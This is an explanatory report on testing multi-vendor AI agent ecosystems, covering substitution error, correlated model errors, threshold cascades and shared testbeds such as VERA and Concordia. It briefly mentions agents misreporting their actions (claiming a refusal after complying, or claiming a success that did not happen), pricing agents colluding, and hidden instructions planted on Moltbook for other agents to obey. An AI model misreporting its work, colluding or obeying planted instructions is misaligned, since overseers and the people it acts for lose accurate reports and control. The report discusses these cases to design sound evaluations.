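# Simulating multi-vendor agent ecosystems that no single developer controls

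## What a multi-vendor agent ecosystem is and why no one can copy it

An AI agent is a large language model, together with the software around it, that plans, acts and observes in a loop on someone's behalf. It may search the web, fill in forms, write to people or spend money. A multi-vendor agent ecosystem is a population of such agents from several companies, whose actions affect one another and which nobody controls as a whole. Running a copy of the ecosystem would help predict how it will behave, but no one can copy it because its parts belong to different owners, most of whom keep them private.

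Ecosystems of this kind are only beginning to form. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. The companies they consulted mostly used agents for internal work that a person could check, or for narrow customer service, and rarely linked agents to one another on purpose. Consumers face fewer internal hurdles than companies do. People already use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check in for flights and manage accounts on the open web, and since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to let an agent buy things for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay.

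Common technical standards make further links easy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, of which 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data, and six supported Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and co-authors, 2025) described the spread of agents and these standards as a sign that a new economic layer was inevitable. Most companies' practice in 2026 does not justify the word "inevitable", though the direction is clear enough.

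### Models, scaffolds and principals

An agent is built around a model, a program that takes text as input and returns text. Other software has to turn that output into an action, such as a click or a payment, and pass the result back so that the model can produce the next step. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs this loop the harness, and use scaffold only for the part that supplies tools, memory and access to outside services. Other writers use scaffold for everything around the model, including its standing instructions and limits. The wider sense suits this subject better because outsiders can seldom see the boundary between the two parts.

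A vendor is a company that builds or supplies agents or the models inside them. One agent can have two vendors, because many companies build their product on a model rented from another company. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. When agents with different principals deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty agent. If a shopper's agent haggles with a shop's agent, the shop's agent is the counterparty agent to the shopper's, and the shopper has no control over how it works.

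### A thousand households and a price cut

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, each household has an agent that watches the electricity market and is allowed to switch retailers on the household's behalf. Vendor A supplied 500 of the agents, vendor B 300 and vendor C 200. At noon, one retailer cuts its price. The problem is to predict how many households switch within the hour.

The retailer would like to know this before it cuts its price, since it has to buy power for every customer who joins. Its rivals and the market's regulator also want to know, for their own reasons. Reid and colleagues describe how such a market could go wrong. A small price cut leads many agents to switch at once, the surge leads the retailer to raise its price again, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest retailer, which raises its price in turn. Customers would keep moving together from one retailer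 to another, faster than in any human market so far.

To simulate the population, the tester puts agents into an artificial market and lets them act on one another. The tester sets the opening prices, gives each agent its household's data and instructions, and announces the cut. In each round, every agent receives the current prices and returns an action (stay, switch, or ask for a quote), the environment updates the contracts, and the retailers adjust their prices. At the end of the simulated hour, the tester counts the switches. Because a language model can return different answers to the same input, the tester repeats the simulation many times and looks at how much the counts vary.

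Researchers have long run simulations of this type, called agent-based models, in which a few written rules stand in for each participant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic difficulty as a trade-off between resembling the world closely enough to predict it and staying simple enough to analyse. The paper also considers a large population of the most advanced agents too expensive to run. Enough money could solve that problem for 1,000 households, but it would not get the tester a copy of vendor B's agent.

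### Three tiers of governance and the joint evaluation gap

How much of a system anyone can test depends on who governs it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. An IT department, for example, might run one agent to sort incoming requests and others to reset passwords or grant access. It can put them all in a sandbox, in the configuration it plans to use, and observe them over many rounds. This is hard to do well because the number of possible states grows steeply with the number of agents, and the agents adapt to each other. But the department doesn't depend on another company for access to the system. That remains largely true even if the models come from several vendors, because the department controls the accounts, scaffolds and instructions.

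Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules, but each governs only its own agents. The participants may agree on the rules among themselves, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because an international framework covers both.

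Open environments have no governing body. An agent meets counterparties that no one vouches for, and its owner may not know who they act for, what they are trying to do, or whether they are agents or people. An organisation enters this tier by deploying its agents in such an environment, however capable those agents are.

The household agents' market could be federated or open. It is federated if a comparison site admits only agents whose vendors have signed its terms, and open if the agents visit the retailers' websites directly.

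At the federated tier, Reid and colleagues describe a "joint evaluation gap", meaning that no single participant can evaluate the whole system its agents belong to. The gap exists because the behaviour that matters appears only when the agents interact, and because no organisation can see the design, settings, logs or monitoring of the others. Reid and colleagues propose that the shared rules make joint testing compulsory. Without joint testing, a company can build plausible counterparties itself, perhaps from more instances of its own agent, but the results will depend heavily on its guesses.

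The gap is even wider in open environments, because the list of counterparties has no fixed limit and keeps changing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of other booking agents. Six months later it competes with dozens of them for the same scarce slots, and the old test result is a poor guide to how it will do.

### What an outsider lacks

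If the electricity retailer tried to build the simulation anyway, it would lack four things, and each gap has a real example among agents already on the market.

A tester has no copy of the models. According to Staufer and colleagues, only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own proprietary models, and most other agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs on the company's own model inside a virtual computer that the company hosts, so a tester can give it tasks but cannot copy it, keep a fixed version or inspect its internals. The small number of model families makes testing somewhat easier, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of them, as Staufer and colleagues point out. A tester can also often rent access to the same family that a vendor uses.

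Picking the wrong model family can change the answer, though. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who placed populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents in a repeated game where each agent gains by being selfish but all gain by cooperating. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. The Claude populations kept cooperating at a rate of around 80 to 90 per cent, while GPT-4 started near 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini often fell below 60. The result matters because the differences were so large. The ranking doesn't carry over to today's products, since those models are old now and each population held only one kind.

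The retailer also lacks the agents' scaffolds. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents they studied were fully closed at the product level, and only seven had an open framework or harness. Even the parties that jointly make an agent may each see only part of it, as with Breeze, from the business-software company HubSpot. A business builds a Breeze agent by filling in fields in ready-made prompts, and the underlying model comes from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves.

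Two products on the same model can therefore behave quite differently. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) notes that developers usually write scaffolding to improve an agent in one domain, sometimes at the expense of others, which makes the agent a specialist. In the electricity market, the outcome could depend on how often the scaffold checks prices. If vendor A's agents check every five minutes and vendor B's check once a day, most of B's 300 households will not respond to a price change within the hour, whatever model B's agents use.

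A copy of the ecosystem would also lack the agents' private data and instructions. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. Reid and colleagues cite this as a forerunner of agents bargaining with agents, although the suppliers are still mostly represented by people. Suppliers would benefit from knowing those limits, so Walmart has good reason to keep them secret. A household's agent holds the household's meter readings and budget, and perhaps an instruction never to give up a green tariff. Some of this information is commercially sensitive and some is personal, so a vendor willing to lend its software might still be unable to share its customers' data and instructions.

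The last thing missing is the make-up of the population, meaning how many agents of each kind there are, who owns them and which ones affect which others. The invented example states the split of 500, 300 and 200, but there is no such breakdown for real markets. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers counted more than 1.5 million agents but could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person, so a simulation that treated every account as an independent participant would have been wrong.

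Agents are hard to count from the outside partly because many do not disclose that they are agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents, and six used browser signatures that imitate ordinary human traffic. Only seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that would let a website recognise them, so the electricity retailer may not be able to tell which of yesterday's visitors were agents.

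### Why testing each agent alone does not fill the gap

Even if every vendor tests its own agent thoroughly, the agents can still cause trouble when they interact, as the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows. US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume ran at several times the level of the day before. Hammond and colleagues use the crash as their example of a feedback loop among automated traders. One program's sales lower the price, the other programs react to the lower price by selling too, and the price falls further, faster than a person can step in.

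When one of those programs runs alone against a recording of the previous day's prices, nothing alarming happens, because the recorded prices don't change when the program sells. The loop exists only when the programs trade against each other, so a solo test would not reveal it, however careful.

The crash is an imperfect precedent because those programs contained no language models, and more recent studies have concluded that the algorithms worsened the crash but didn't cause it. The mechanism still applies to language-model agents, because it needs only fast participants that respond to the same signal, as the household agents do. Vendor A's agent could pass a thousand tests by moving the family to the cheaper tariff every time, but the retailer would still have several hundred new customers by one o'clock and no power bought for them.

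Agents are more likely to act in sync when their vendors build on the same model. If vendors A and B share a model, their 800 agents may make the same choice at the same moment for the same reason, and the market then has fewer independent decision-makers than households.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report on agents under a single organisation, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hammond and colleagues group the ways this can happen into three types: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as the pricing agents of rival shops, may collude. In all three, each agent can work as intended and do what its principal asked while adding to a harm that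 appears only in the system as a whole.

In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested what share of factual questions the model could still answer from the text. That share fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, although a check on any single rewrite would have found only a modest loss.

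A group's abilities, like its failures, are hard to predict from its members alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that produce a financial analysis together: one assigns the work and writes the summary, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and the last runs code on them. None of the four could do the job alone, so testing each one separately would not show that they can do it together. They also argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network where no single agent has it. That is a much bigger claim, which they offer as a hypothesis about future networks, and the case for testing agents together does not depend on it.

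The urgency of that case is debatable. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare, and much of the evidence since then comes from laboratory games and analogies with older software. There is also some field evidence. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Riegler and Gautam recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions on Moltbook for other agents to read and obey. An agent tested only with its own user would not have encountered any of these attempts.

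### Five ways round the missing parts

Schmidt Sciences' call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, names the need for realistic and repeatable test environments as the first major bottleneck in this field. Researchers and companies have five broad ways of working without a full copy of the population. Vendors can enter their own agents into a shared testbed, where they all run together. A vendor that will not hand over its agent can offer it sealed, so that testers can run or query the real agent without inspecting it. Testers can use public models to build stand-ins for agents they cannot obtain, and can publish some of these as reference agents for others to use unchanged. They can also fit a proxy agent to the recorded behaviour of one particular product, such as vendor B's agent, so that it responds to price cuts roughly as that product has in the past.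 Finally, companies can share data about their agents and users, such as how many are active, what instructions the agents commonly carry and how often users switch agents.

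## How replacing agents distorts a simulation's result

If a tester cannot get vendor B's agent and runs a public model in its place, the simulated number of switching households may differ from the real number. The difference can be large even if the public model behaves, on average, exactly like vendor B's agent.

### Defining substitution error

Three things decide how the electricity market turns out. Each agent has a behaviour rule, r, which gives the probability of every action open to it after anything it might have observed. The connections between agents, C, settle whose actions reach whom. The environment, E, covers the rest, including the retailers' prices, the households' meter data and the order of events. With 1,000 agents, the outcome is

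Y = F(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₀₀₀; C, E)

where Y is the number of households that switch within the hour. The rules involve chance, so Y varies from run to run, and the tester has to choose a summary of it, such as its average or the probability that it exceeds 500. Substitution error is the change in that summary when the tester replaces some of the rules and keeps C and E the same:

substitution error = S[F(r′; C, E)] − S[F(r; C, E)]

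S is the chosen summary, r is the list of the real agents' rules, and r′ is the same list with the substitutes' rules swapped in. A wrong price or a missing connection also distorts a simulation, but those are separate errors with their own remedies. Nobody can calculate the substitution error for a whole ecosystem, because the second term requires the real agents. Testers have to estimate it from smaller experiments or reason about its likely size.

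*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is not enough to compare each substitute with its original, one at a time, and check that the two choose each action equally often. The paper studies language models that stand in for people in social experiments, but the proof applies to any substitute.

It uses a game in which two players each pick 0 or 1, twice. Both pick at random in the first round, and player 1 repeats that pick in the second. If player 2 cannot see player 1's first pick, player 2 also repeats their own, and the two match in the second round half the time. If player 2 can see it, a human copies it and the players always match, while the model in the example picks the opposite and they never match. Every player in every version picks 1 half the time, so a check that looked at each player separately would find the model a perfect substitute for the human.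 Yet showing player 2 the pick raises the matching rate among humans and lowers it with the model, so a simulation using the model would get the direction of the effect wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice, in 30 simulated experiments based on classic studies of people. The best model scored 0.847 when it only predicted the direction of an effect, and 0.453 when it had to produce the effect by playing the participants. A language model may well be a better substitute for another language model than for a person, so these scores are weak evidence of how large the error would be in an agent market.

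### The same average, a different spread

Suppose the 1,000 agents in the electricity market ignore one another and each switches with probability 0.3. The expected number of switchers is 300 no matter how similar the agents are, but the spread around 300 depends on their similarity.

The figure of 0.3 is an average over many price cuts. One retailer's announcement might sound like a definite saving and lead most agents built on a certain model to switch, while another's wording might deter nearly all of them. When agents react alike to the same announcement, their choices are correlated. At a correlation of 0, one agent's choice doesn't help predict another's, and at 1 they always make the same choice.

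The variance of the total has a part for each agent and a part for each pair of agents. An agent that switches with probability 0.3 contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each pair contributes 0.21 times its correlation, and the formula counts it twice, once in each order. Vendor A's 500 agents make 500 × 499 = 249,500 ordered pairs, vendor B's 300 make 89,700 and vendor C's 200 make 39,800, which comes to 379,000 pairs within vendors. All 1,000 agents make 1,000 × 999 = 999,000, so the remaining 620,000 pairs join agents from different vendors. Therefore

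variance = 0.21 × (1,000 + 379,000 × within-vendor correlation + 620,000 × cross-vendor correlation)

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from 300. The last column of the table assumes that the counts roughly follow a bell curve.

| Population | Correlation within vendors | Correlation across vendors | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 500 switchers |
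|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | 0 | 14 | practically none |
| Three vendors' agents | 0.3 | 0.05 | 175 | 13% |
| One model standing in for all | 0.3 | 0.3 | 251 | 21% |

If the second row is the truth and the retailer can handle 500 new customers, about one price cut in eight will overwhelm it. Two testers could both report the correct average of 300 and still misjudge that risk. A tester who measured each agent's switching rate correctly, but then replaced every agent with a weighted coin, would produce the first row. Nearly all the simulated counts would fall between 270 and 330, and the retailer would go ahead, believing it could easily handle the new customers. A tester who ran all 1,000 households on one public model would produce the third row and predict that one cut in five would overwhelm the retailer. The retailer might then pay for reserve power it doesn't need,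 or drop a price cut it could have afforded.

A bigger market does not much reduce the variation for the three vendors' agents. With a million households in the same proportions, the standard deviation is still about 17 per cent of the total, compared with 0.05 per cent (458 households) for independent agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation that remains a floor, because adding agents never removes it. In survey statistics, n equally correlated answers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation. By that formula, the 1,000 households vary as much as about seven independent ones would, or about three if a single model is behind them all.

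Ross and colleagues also explain why a single stand-in distorts the spread. They split the part of an agent's behaviour that its basic strategy doesn't explain into three components: one shared across its vendor's model family, one shared by the whole population (from reading the same news, for instance) and one unique to the agent. In the second row of the table, these account for 25, 5 and 70 per cent of the variance respectively. If one model runs every agent, the vendor's 25 per cent is also shared by the whole population.

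A simulation can get the average and the correlations right and still get the frequency of extremes wrong. If each of the 1,000 agents follows one common choice with probability 0.55 and otherwise decides for itself, the average is still 300 and the correlation still 0.3. But the count lands near either 136 or 683, and it passes 500 in 30 per cent of runs instead of 21 per cent.

### Evidence on how alike the vendors' models are

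The correlations in the table are invented. The closest real measurements mostly concern shared mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so making the same mistakes is better evidence that they are similar.

The largest such study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often they gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent on Hugging Face and 60 per cent on Helm. If wrong answers were picked at random, they would match 13 per cent and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

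Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more of their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A tester who counts vendors may therefore overestimate how much the models differ.

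They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and used the ratings in a simulated job market. Every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been wrong for the job. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75 per cent would get none. Simulating this market with a single model would therefore overstate exclusion almost fourfold.

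Newer models seem to be at least as alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language-comprehension items to nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items and right on 290. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item and right on about 29. A simulation with independent agents would leave out most of these unanimous results.

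Error correlations are higher still in forecasting, at least for an earlier generation of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives the usual range for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

If switching agents resemble judges in this respect, the table's cross-vendor figure of 0.05 is much too low, and some substitutions are safer than the table suggests. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so swapping one company's leading model for another's might hardly change the spread. But the correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and open-weight models are the easiest for testers to obtain. If every correlation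 in the variance formula is 0.4, the standard deviation is 290. Replacing vendor A's agents with an open-weight model that correlates at 0.07 with the other vendors' agents lowers it to 222, which makes the market look calmer than it is.

All of this assumes that models which make the same mistakes in a test also take the same actions in a market. Ross and colleagues measured actions directly by putting seven models through 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value explained. The remainders had a correlation of about 0.5 between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

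That last result is weaker than it sounds because seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to rule out the company effect that Kim and colleagues found with far more data. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of the randomness of individual trades, so two agents acting once each would probably be less alike than the averages. Their finding on capability is more convincing because Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in test answers.

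The correlation between agents also depends on what they read. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value of the asset was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When language models did all the trading, prices strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as in a market of random traders. With mixed comments, the same models kept prices closer to the true value than the random traders did. A correlation measured while agents are reading mixed comments could therefore be far too low for a period when the comments all agree.

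### Thresholds and feedback

So far the household agents have ignored each other. Suppose instead that a comparison site shows how many households have switched today, and that some agents are instructed to switch once enough others have.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed this kind of situation using a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot then ends with one rioter because nobody else is willing to be second.

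In general, the share of people taking part in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current level of participation. Participation stops growing when the next round's share equals the current one, and a small change in the mix of thresholds can greatly change where it stops. Granovetter also tried a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. If a stand-in matched the average threshold of vendor B's agents but its thresholds varied slightly less, the simulation could show only a handful of agents switching when the real agents would switch en masse.

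The one-person example exaggerates how much a single replacement matters, because everyone in it follows a fixed rule. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people depart from their thresholds by chance, about 3 per cent of the time on average. Most of the sensitivity to single replacements vanished, because sooner or later someone acted early and prompted the next person to act. Language-model agents are also somewhat random, which may make their simulations less sensitive too. But people in the threshold model depart from their thresholds independently. If agents built on the same language model all hesitate over the same announcement, there may be no one to act early.

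Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed 1,000 agents, all using a small Mistral model, in simulated social networks. Each agent saw a political post, the number of accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. The researchers measured how often the model shared the post in each situation and replaced the agents with random draws at those rates. The draws closely reproduced how far posts spread among the original agents.

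They then used a cruder substitute, which responded only to the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared a post and ignored how many contacts the agent had. In the network with the most unequal connections, its predictions of the percentage of agents that would share a post were wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. The real agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but they shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time when 20 of 100 had. The crude substitute made no error in a network where every agent had the same number of contacts, so nobody could have judged its accuracy without knowing how the agents were connected.

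Baumann and Starnini point out that the detailed substitute was bound to do well, because their agents had no memory and received only the post and two numbers. A commercial agent responds to much more than that, and its errors can build up over many steps.

Substitution does the most damage when G, the average number of further sharers that each additional sharer leads to, is close to 1. One extra sharer adds 1 + G + G² + …, or 1 / (1 − G), to the total. In the electricity market, a substitute that causes five switches too many would add 10 to the final count if G is 0.5, and 50 if G is 0.9. The multiplier grows without limit as G approaches 1, the point at which a small beginning can spread through the whole population. The formula holds only for small errors, but it explains why a substitute can look accurate in a calm market and fail in one that is close to tipping.

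How strongly agents follow each other also depends on their vendors' instructions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding test that financial professionals had taken earlier. Off-the-shelf models relied on their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the humans, and so followed the crowd less. When explicitly told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A stand-in without vendor B's private instructions could therefore fail to reproduce the feedback between agents that the tester is looking for.

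### Questions that tolerate substitution

Whether these errors matter depends on what the tester wants to know. Sometimes the question is only whether a failure can happen, such as whether a price cut could set off the chase from retailer to retailer that Reid and colleagues describe. One simulated chase among stand-ins shows that agents of that kind can produce it. To apply the finding to the real market, the tester needs reason to think the real agents share the features that caused the chase, such as checking prices every few minutes and switching retailers for small savings. The tester can often check these features on one vendor's product at a time, without assembling the whole population.

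A simulation that produces no chase is much weaker evidence than one that does, because the agent that would have started a chase may be one the tester had to replace, like the person with threshold 1 in Granovetter's crowd.

A simulation that replaces real agents with stand-ins can rarely be trusted to show how often a failure happens or how large it gets. The answers depend jointly on the correlations, thresholds and connections, and a stand-in can get any of these wrong while passing every test of its average behaviour. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how a committed minority can overturn a shared convention. This happened in populations built on different models, but the size of minority required varied with the model and the convention. The result is good evidence that such takeovers are possible, but it is a poor guide to how many agents one would take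 in any particular market. Replacing the model can also change which agents get attention. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), which mixed four models in a simulated social network, the model behind an agent explained 31.7 per cent of the variation in comments per post, while its assigned persona explained 5.6 per cent.

A simulation with the wrong agents may not even show a regulator whether a market is calmer with a cap on price changes than without one. In the two-player game of Zheng and colleagues, the substitute responded to a change in exactly the opposite way from the agent it replaced. Such a comparison is safer if its result stays the same when the tester tries several quite different substitutes.

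Replacing agents can leave averages unchanged. The expected number of switchers is correct, at 300, in every row of the table, and would be for any substitute with the correct switching rate, provided that the agents don't react to each other.

A rough range is sometimes enough even for a question about frequency. With a capacity of 500 and the bell-curve assumption, the retailer's chance of being overwhelmed passes 1 in 100 once the average correlation among the agents reaches about 0.034. The correlations measured between leading models are around ten times that or more, so even if switching agents are much less alike than judges or traders, the retailer has good reason to hold some reserve. Deciding how much is harder, because covering 99 price cuts in 100 would take power for about 710 new households if the table's second row is right and about 880 if the third is.

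## Shared testbeds where companies enter their own agents

The surest way to avoid substitution error is for each vendor to bring its own agent. In a shared testbed, an operator builds an environment, several parties connect their agents to it, and the operator records how the agents interact. In the electricity market, the real agents would supply the behaviour rules, and the tester would have to invent only the connections and the environment.

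The best-documented testbeds do not yet let companies enter complete agents of their own. Entrants to the Concordia Contest wrote their own scaffolds but all had to use the same model. Vending-Bench Arena compares models, not the products that vendors build on them. The UK's Scaling Trust Arena is expected to accept complete agents, but it has not opened yet.

### One session, from connection to score

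Suppose vendor A's household agent has to agree on an electricity price with a retailer's agent from another company. Vendor A connects its agent to the testbed through a common interface, a fixed set of commands for receiving messages, replying and using tools. The agent can keep running on vendor A's computers, or vendor A can give the software to the testbed's operator.

The operator then sends each agent a task and some private information. It tells the household's agent that the family will pay at most 30 cents a unit, and the retailer's agent that it may sell for as little as 24. It tells neither agent the other's limit. The operator also gives each agent rules, such as never to reveal its limit. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), in which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency sought a partner to build the Scaling Trust Arena, calls such rules security policies.

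The agents now exchange offers. The environment delivers each message, carries out actions such as signing a contract, and updates what each agent can see. It also logs every message and action with a timestamp. The session ends when the agents sign, one walks away, or they run out of turns.

The operator scores the result from the log. The two limits leave 6 cents to divide. If the agents settle on 26 cents, the household's agent gets 4 of the 6 and scores 0.67, while the retailer's agent scores 0.33. If they fail to agree, both score zero. The operator separately checks whether either agent broke a rule. For example, a household agent that wrote "we can't go above 30" has leaked its limit, even if it got a good price. One session is weak evidence, so the operator repeats it with other limits and counterparties.

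### Connecting agents built in different ways

Agents from different companies start up, receive messages, call tools and store records in different ways. An adapter is a small program that translates between one agent and the testbed. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a test system that used adapters to connect to four agent frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each adapter delivered the testers' messages in the form its agent expected, gave the agent access to the test's tools, collected its replies and converted its records to a common format. The adapters did not change how the agents planned or acted.

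All tool calls went through a gateway between the agent and the test's own email, payment, messaging, code-hosting and search services. When an agent looked up a payment, for example, the gateway passed on the request and recorded both the true answer and the one the agent received. The two could differ because the testers altered some answers to simulate an attack.

An agent may claim to have refused a harmful request after carrying it out, or claim success when nothing has changed. Feng and colleagues therefore first checked the state of the environment, such as whether the money had moved. If that was inconclusive, they used the log of tool calls, and they relied on the agent's own words only as a last resort. A market testbed needs the same caution, since an agent that reports a completed switch may never have signed the contract.

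A faulty adapter can make a good agent score poorly. On harmless tasks, success rates in VERA ranged from 58 per cent for OpenClaw to 80 per cent for Claude Code. Runs that broke down for technical reasons counted as failures, and the frameworks did not all work with the same models, so the gap does not measure the frameworks alone. Vendors should be able to check their adapters before the scored sessions begin.

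VERA shows that a testbed can connect very different agents. It tested them one at a time, each in its own sandbox, so it doesn't show how they would interact. To run them together, the operator also has to decide when each agent may act. Taking turns is simplest, but it would erase the difference between a household agent that checks prices every five minutes and one that checks once a day.

### Cross-play and the Concordia Contest

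A vendor can easily test its agent against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. Copies tend to behave alike, such as in how they phrase an offer or when they concede, so they may cooperate more easily than agents from different developers would. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners or rivals that other people made.

Suppose a retailer offers a discount to any two households that sign up together, but the households' agents must first agree on a tariff. The invented figures below show the share of pairs that agree.

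| | With vendor A's agent | With vendor B's agent | With vendor C's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's agent | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Vendor B's agent | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Vendor C's agent | 30% | 50% | 85% |

If each of the three vendors tested only its own agents together, the agreement rates would be 90, 80 and 85 per cent. The average, weighted by the number of households, would be 86 per cent. But if the 1,000 households pair up at random, 62 per cent of the pairs join agents from different vendors, and only 63 per cent of all pairs reach an agreement, a result no vendor could have discovered alone.

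With the full table, a tester can also recalculate the result for other market shares without rerunning the agents. This works only if agents interact in pairs and the rest of the market doesn't affect their behavior. If larger groups interact, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. For example, 25 different agents can form 300 pairs but 53,130 groups of five.

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied cross-play to language-model agents. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The teams wrote only the scaffolds. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better model.

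The contest had five types of text-based scenario. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike or keep earning, and the boss raises wages only if enough of them strike. In another, friends try to end up in the same pub although they prefer different ones, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed. In a third, merchants haggle over fruit, and in a fourth, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. The last is a reality show in which contestants talk before playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by being selfish but both do better if they both cooperate. A program called the Game Master received each agent's attempted actions, determined what happened, sent the agents descriptions of what they could observe, and calculated the scores.

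Each scenario ran in two versions. In the resident version, most players were copies of the entrant's agent and the rest were background players that the organisers had written. This tested whether a cooperative group could hold together when some background players did not cooperate. In the visitor version, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. A vendor with half the electricity market is roughly in the resident's position, and a new vendor is roughly in the visitor's.

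The teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked them on 14 new ones with new background players. The few agents with the highest ratings then played one another in the final, the only full cross-play among entrants.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent", a simple baseline, and many did worse than it. Smith and colleagues had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to require. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

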